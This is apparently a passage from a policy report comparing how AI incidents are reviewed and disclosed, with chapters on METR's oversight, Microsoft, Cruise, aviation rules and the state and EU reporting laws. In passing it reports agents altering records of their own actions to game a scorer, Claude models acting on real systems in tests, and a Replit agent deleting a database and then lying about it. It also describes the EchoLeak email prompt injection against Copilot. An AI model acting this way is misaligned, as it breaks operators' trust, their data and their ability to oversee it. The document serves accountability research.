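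Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that comparable ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

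The social ties are a conflict of interest, but they didn't stop METR from publishing that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. METR has some financial protection, since it takes no fees for these assessments and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, but donors can't guarantee it access to an AI company.

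Embedded evaluators also create a security risk for the companies that admit them. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could cite such incidents when limiting access, whether it is worried about security or just wants an excuse.

### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

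Outside the AI industry, some investigators answer to governments rather than to the company under review. One of them found that a large technology company had left up an explanation it knew was wrong.

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to pose as legitimate users and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. On September 6 Microsoft published what it presented as the results of its investigation. Microsoft said the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, an automatic record of a program's failure, and the hackers had probably taken it from there through an engineer's account.

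The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. It found that Microsoft had no crash dump containing the key and still didn't know how the hackers had obtained it. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its September post was inaccurate, but didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to.

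The September error could have been an honest guess, but the following four months are much harder to excuse because Microsoft had already conceded the point in private. Outsiders seldom get such clear evidence of what a company knew and when. The public has this evidence only because the Board could question Microsoft confidentially and then publish the answers.

The Board could not issue subpoenas, and Microsoft cooperated voluntarily. The company probably had little choice in practice, since the US government was a victim of the intrusion and a major customer.

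### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, faced regulators with much stronger powers. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists that its car had "braked aggressively" and did not mention the dragging. It kept using that statement after its staff had learned about the dragging. The next day it met several regulators and tried to play them the full video, but no one from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department demanded the complete footage, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

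Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. Although Cruise had paid for the review, the report blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the October 3 meetings, and that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the initial collision. But by the time the report came out, Cruise had lost its permits and its chief executive, so it had more to gain from a harsh report than a gentle one.

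The law firm's findings on intent were milder than what Cruise later admitted. The firm concluded that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing the whole video, and that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and California's utilities regulator had fined it $112,500.

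These fines were small for a company of General Motors' size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in its most important market.

### How aviation does it

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN agency ICAO maintains, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it through an authority that must be independent. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it is separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. Investigators have a right to the wreckage, flight recordings and relevant records, so they don't have to negotiate with the airline or manufacturer for data.

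The manufacturer still takes part, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The country that built the aircraft can appoint a representative, who may bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. But they may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without permission. The US National Transportation Safety Board enforced a similar rule in June 2024, after Boeing gave journalists non-public details about a panel that blew off one of its 737s in flight and speculated about the cause. The board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information and said it would subpoena any further records it needed.

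Annex 13 also gives the countries involved 60 days to comment on a draft report. The investigating authority must either amend the report to reflect the substance of their comments or, if the commenting country wishes, attach the comments to it. Readers can then see many of the disagreements, which they can't in the METR and Redwood report. If significant new evidence appears later, the authority must reopen the investigation.

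Countries sometimes ignore these rules, and many final reports take longer than the recommended year. The system also suits accidents that leave physical wreckage. A company can delete or retrain a model, so even with the same powers, an investigator of AI failures would need a rule requiring companies to preserve the model involved.

### Terms and powers compared

| Review | Who chose the investigators | What they could examine | Control over the text |
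|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, without payment | Seven questions, mainly July 7 to 13; transcripts and staff, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact |
| METR on Anthropic's incidents, from September 2026 | Anthropic | Eight weeks, extendable; transcripts and confidential information from staff | No findings published by early December |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Anthropic, without payment | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
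| Jurkovic and colleagues on an Anthropic risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic | The report alone | Anthropic could veto or redact but did neither |
| Anthropic's standing arrangement | Anthropic | Access like an employee's for six METR staff | No veto; limited redactions |
| OpenAI's standing arrangement | OpenAI | An agreed scope for each of four organizations | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
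| Cyber Safety Review Board on Microsoft | US government | Whatever Microsoft supplied voluntarily | The Board |
| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Cruise, which paid | Company documents and employees | Cruise published the report |
| Air accidents under Annex 13 | The country where the accident happened | Wreckage, recordings and records, by right | The investigating authority, after comments |

Microsoft corrected its post because the Cyber Safety Review Board knew what the company had said in private and was about to publish its own report. Regulators got a full account from Cruise because they could demand the video, revoke the company's permits and punish false reports. Aviation investigators rarely have to force a correction, because they hold the evidence and can stop a manufacturer from publishing its own version first.

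METR has sometimes had access as good as the Board's, and it can usually publish its conclusions. But it can't force a company to hand over documents or penalize a company for misleading it. If a company keeps a false statement on its website, METR can only say so publicly, and only if it has seen the evidence and the company has no right to redact the point. Government officials have stronger tools. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and legal duties to report incidents could give other agencies grounds to demand records.

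Official investigators can lose their positions too. The Cyber Safety Review Board was established under an executive order, not a statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the Board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. At the time, the Board was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and it never finished its report.

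## Reporting rules and what a report should contain

California and the European Union already require some AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. The reports go to officials, and none of these laws gives the public a right to read them. The laws also cover far fewer failures than company postmortems do.

### What the law requires

The two American laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their texts appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the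 deadlines for high-risk systems.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026, but see below | August 2025 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | The same | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
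| Cause | Not required | Not required | The company must investigate | Root-cause analysis, if the company has signed the EU's code of practice |
| Later corrections | Optional | Optional | A complete report can follow an incomplete one | A final report gives the definitive cause |
| Public access | None, apart from yearly anonymous summaries from 2027 | None, apart from yearly anonymous summaries from 2028 | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |

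In California and New York, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
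- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to draw out such deception don't count.

It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale. The last category might apply, because some agents altered records of their own actions and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the alterations were small and aimed at an automated scorer. The incidents Anthropic reported in July fit less well, because its models used a connection that was open by mistake. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's praise of Hitler and Claude Code's decline would probably not count.

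A report under California's SB 53 needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a public postmortem, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that makes a reasonable, honest mistake about the cause therefore doesn't break the law, and the reporting section doesn't require it to correct the mistake when it learns more.

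New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The bill preserves the developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. It also allows a new state office to consider making companies publish information after an incident, which could eventually make the law much more useful to the public.

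Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The company must report an incident immediately once it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). It must also investigate without altering the evidence. The law doesn't specify how to investigate, according to AI Investigations, an online guide for people who examine AI failures.

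It isn't certain that anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. An amending law (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before Article 73 was due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and lasts until December 2, 2027, for many systems. That would leave out Article 73, which is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 73*). But the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed duties when lawmakers first agreed on the change. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part.

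The European Commission was late with its guidance too. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025 (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*), but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to fall under the rules for general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code under which companies would report the model's outputs and the factors behind them "as far as possible". Of the four sets of rules, this set comes closest to requiring the explanation that readers of a postmortem want.

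But the EU's definition depends on actual harm. Anthropic's eleven months without biological-weapons filters on its contractors' platforms would probably not count, because the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Telling officials but not the public

A company may tell a regulator things it would leave out of a blog post. Customers and competitors won't read the report, so the company can describe a security flaw it hasn't fixed yet or quote a user's conversation. According to act legal, the Commission has also assured companies that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

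Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public incident databases and found that both relied on volunteers and offered no incentive to report. They suspect that fear of privacy breaches keeps some people from reporting. Four named people had submitted about half the incidents in one of the two, the AI Incident Database.

Companies still have reasons to be cautious when reports are confidential. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can sue for the fines. Neither state's reporting section bars plaintiffs from using a report in court, a protection Congress gave aviation reports in 1934. A careful lawyer may still advise a company to write only what the form requires, which is very little in both states.

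The public cannot compare what a company told officials with what it published. CalMatters (2025) reported that California will share incident reports with lawmakers and the governor but not with people who file records requests, and even the officials may receive copies with trade secrets removed. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* promised wider access to incident reports than California allows, but the final text lets the office share them only with other parts of government. Both states' yearly summaries must be anonymous and combine incidents, so nobody could use them to check one company's postmortem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report in California.

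Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the incident data or regularly reporting trends to an oversight body. A regulator could also compare each confidential report with the company's public account and demand a correction where they conflict. Microsoft's false explanation of how its key was stolen stayed online for four months after the company privately admitted the error. Such a rule would have given officials a reason to act sooner.

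### A federal investigator

Neither state law gives anyone the powers of an aviation investigator, who can collect evidence without the company's permission. Ezell and colleagues want governments to build the technical capacity to analyze causes and to make companies keep incident data, as governments have done in aviation and finance. An investigator with such powers could have asked OpenAI why staff let the agents' run continue in June, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. In September 2026, the Senate heard testimony from the president of METR, an outside reviewer, but METR had seen only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

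The biggest obstacle is probably staffing. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to investigate AI incidents in depth, and they would have to recruit from the same small pool as the AI companies. The government can also dismiss its investigators, as it did with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Congress could also create a federal duty to report without giving any official the power to investigate and collect evidence. That duty might replace the state ones, because both states can let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead. New York would still require copies of the reports.

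### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent failures into three kinds and list the records that investigators need for each. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that would make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | In the Copilot case | Records needed |
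|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, system prompt, harness | The harness caught neither the hidden instructions nor the leak | Design documents and a log of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, and the tools and information available | Copilot could read an inbox that strangers could write to | The email and details of the tools |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognized them and complied anyway | The model's reasoning and outputs |

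Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public notices describe what happened but leave out the information needed to tell which of the two cognitive errors occurred, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was adequate. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only for flaws visible in a model's behavior, and don't assume that the model thinks like a person.

Anthropic's July 30 diagnosis identified a contextual factor (the open connection) and a system factor (the false statement in the system prompt). It also described the models' cognitive error of mistaking real systems for simulated ones, but didn't discuss whether their training had made them prone to it. A form with a separate field for training would have made that omission easier to see.

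Companies also have to keep records long enough to use them in a postmortem. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored organizations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that the companies would store nothing. The first of Claude's three infrastructure bugs appeared on August 5, 2025, and Anthropic published its postmortem 43 days later. Under a 30-day limit, the earliest evidence would have expired before then unless someone had decided to keep it.

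AI Investigations warns that shutting down an agent can destroy evidence, and advises investigators to treat an agent's statements about itself as artifacts rather than testimony. It cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, falsely claimed that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. Investigators should therefore check whether an agent could have edited its own logs.

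### What the existing forms ask for

Sidhu and colleagues compare several reporting forms. The Commission asks companies what went wrong and the likely cause, but doesn't ask for the definitive root cause until the final report. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a voluntary framework with 29 criteria. Those reporting an incident state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the whole system.

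An open question gives a company more room to choose a comfortable answer. If Amazon were asked for the likely cause of its December outage, it could write "user error". It could choose "human error" on the OECD's form too, but the separate questions about the AI's role would make it harder to leave out Kiro. But a long list of categories is hard to complete in the first few days, and AI Investigations points out that the OECD's criteria don't explain how to establish the facts.

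Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reports to an outside body. A company files its initial, follow-up and final reports under one incident number, so that officials can trace the changes. It marks dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. It describes the system's visible behavior in one field, without causal explanations, and lists suspected causes in another. Separating the two could have stopped Anthropic from presenting its models' supposed beliefs as part of what happened.

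But the template has no place to record how confident the company is in each suspected cause, when staff first saw and dismissed a warning, or how they tested the repair. A company would be most tempted to reassure readers on these points.

### Six norms

The failures described so far suggest six things that a public postmortem should include.

| What to include | What it would expose | Example |
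|---|---|---|
| The date of the first internal warning | A late discovery that looks prompt | OpenAI's July 19 alert came after warnings in May and June |
| Numbers with denominators, and what the search covered | A low count that results from an incomplete search | Anthropic's first search missed a batch of test runs |
| Causes with a level of confidence and rival explanations | A favorable guess stated as fact | xAI called the cause of Grok's posts "independent of the underlying language model" |
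| The tests behind any claim of repair | An installed update that readers take for a cure | Waymo's cars kept passing school buses |
| Dated versions with corrections marked | A false statement that stays online | Microsoft's explanation of its stolen key |
| A date for a second report | A first account that leaves questions open indefinitely | xAI did not clarify whether one change explained all of Grok's behavior in May 2025 |

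Publishing the date of the first warning is legally risky, because plaintiffs could use it as evidence of negligence. Staff might respond by putting fewer warnings in writing. Publishing the date can also be unfair, since companies get many alerts that turn out not to matter, and the important one may be obvious only afterwards. A company could reduce the unfairness by stating how many similar alerts its staff handled around that time, without naming anyone. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will soon give developers another reason to record when they first suspected an incident.

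Suppose the invented clinic company checks a random 2,000 of its assistant's 10,000 messages and finds 40 that went to the wrong clinic. "We found 40" is true, but the best estimate for all the messages is 200, with a 95 percent range of roughly 145 to 255. Readers can work this out only if they know the denominator, which is the number of messages the company checked, and how it chose them. If privacy rules prevent a larger search, the company should say so. A denominator can also mislead if it includes thousands of cases in which the failure could not have happened.

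Publishing rival explanations may confuse customers and will give critics something to quote. A company could also list five possible causes to avoid admitting the one it believes, so it should state which explanation it favors, how strongly, and what evidence would change its mind. A confidence figure such as "70 percent" means little for a single incident, but readers could check such figures across dozens of postmortems, as they could ranges for the number of victims.

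Testing a repair takes time, so in an emergency a company should restore the old version before testing. It can still write, "We have withdrawn the update but have not yet tested whether the problem is gone." If the details of a test would help attackers, the company can publish the number of attempts and failures and keep the prompts private.

Marking a correction in the original post takes almost no effort, but it is more embarrassing than publishing a separate post. Anthropic added a dated correction to its July 30 post to fix the name of the test in OpenAI's incident. It added no such note to the sentence about Claude having "believed" that the package registry was simulated, although it has since conceded elsewhere that this was an overstatement, so someone who finds the post through a search engine will read the old diagnosis.

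A scheduled second report might contain nothing new, or a company might hold back bad news until reporters have lost interest. Listing the open questions in the first report would make it easier to notice if the second did not address them.

Following all six norms for every minor bug would waste effort, especially at a small company. They make the most sense when a failure has harmed outsiders or a model has evaded its developer's control.

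### One claim, rewritten

Anthropic's July 30 diagnosis, which it revised within six weeks, is a good test case for the norms. The company judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a false statement in the prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. The rewritten diagnosis below uses only what Anthropic knew on July 30, except for the date of the second report, which is invented.

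> Version 1, July 30, 2026. We are confident that these incidents could not have happened without the open internet connection in our tests, which we had told Claude did not exist. We lean toward calling this an operational failure, but we don't know how much Claude's dispositions contributed. In its written reasoning for two of the six runs, Claude mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. It may have been mistaken, or it may have been justifying a plan it was already pursuing. In the other four, it recognized that the company was real and continued, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. We have read the transcripts but have not run experiments to test these explanations. We found the six runs by reviewing 141,006, and can't yet say how many we missed. The earliest we have found is from April, and we did not know about the open connection until we began this review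 on July 23. We have stopped our cybersecurity tests but have not tested a fix. We will publish a second report by September 30.

This version keeps the explanation Anthropic preferred, and it would have remained accurate after the company found a fourth incident and ran its experiments. But it is about three times as long as the original and much less reassuring. Anthropic's communications staff could reasonably object that journalists would put "justifying a plan" in the headline, even though the company had no experiment to support that reading.

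But Anthropic did have some evidence for a rival explanation, because Mythos 5 had talked itself out of its objection to publishing the package. The July post included this several paragraphs above the diagnosis but left readers to work out that rival explanation themselves.
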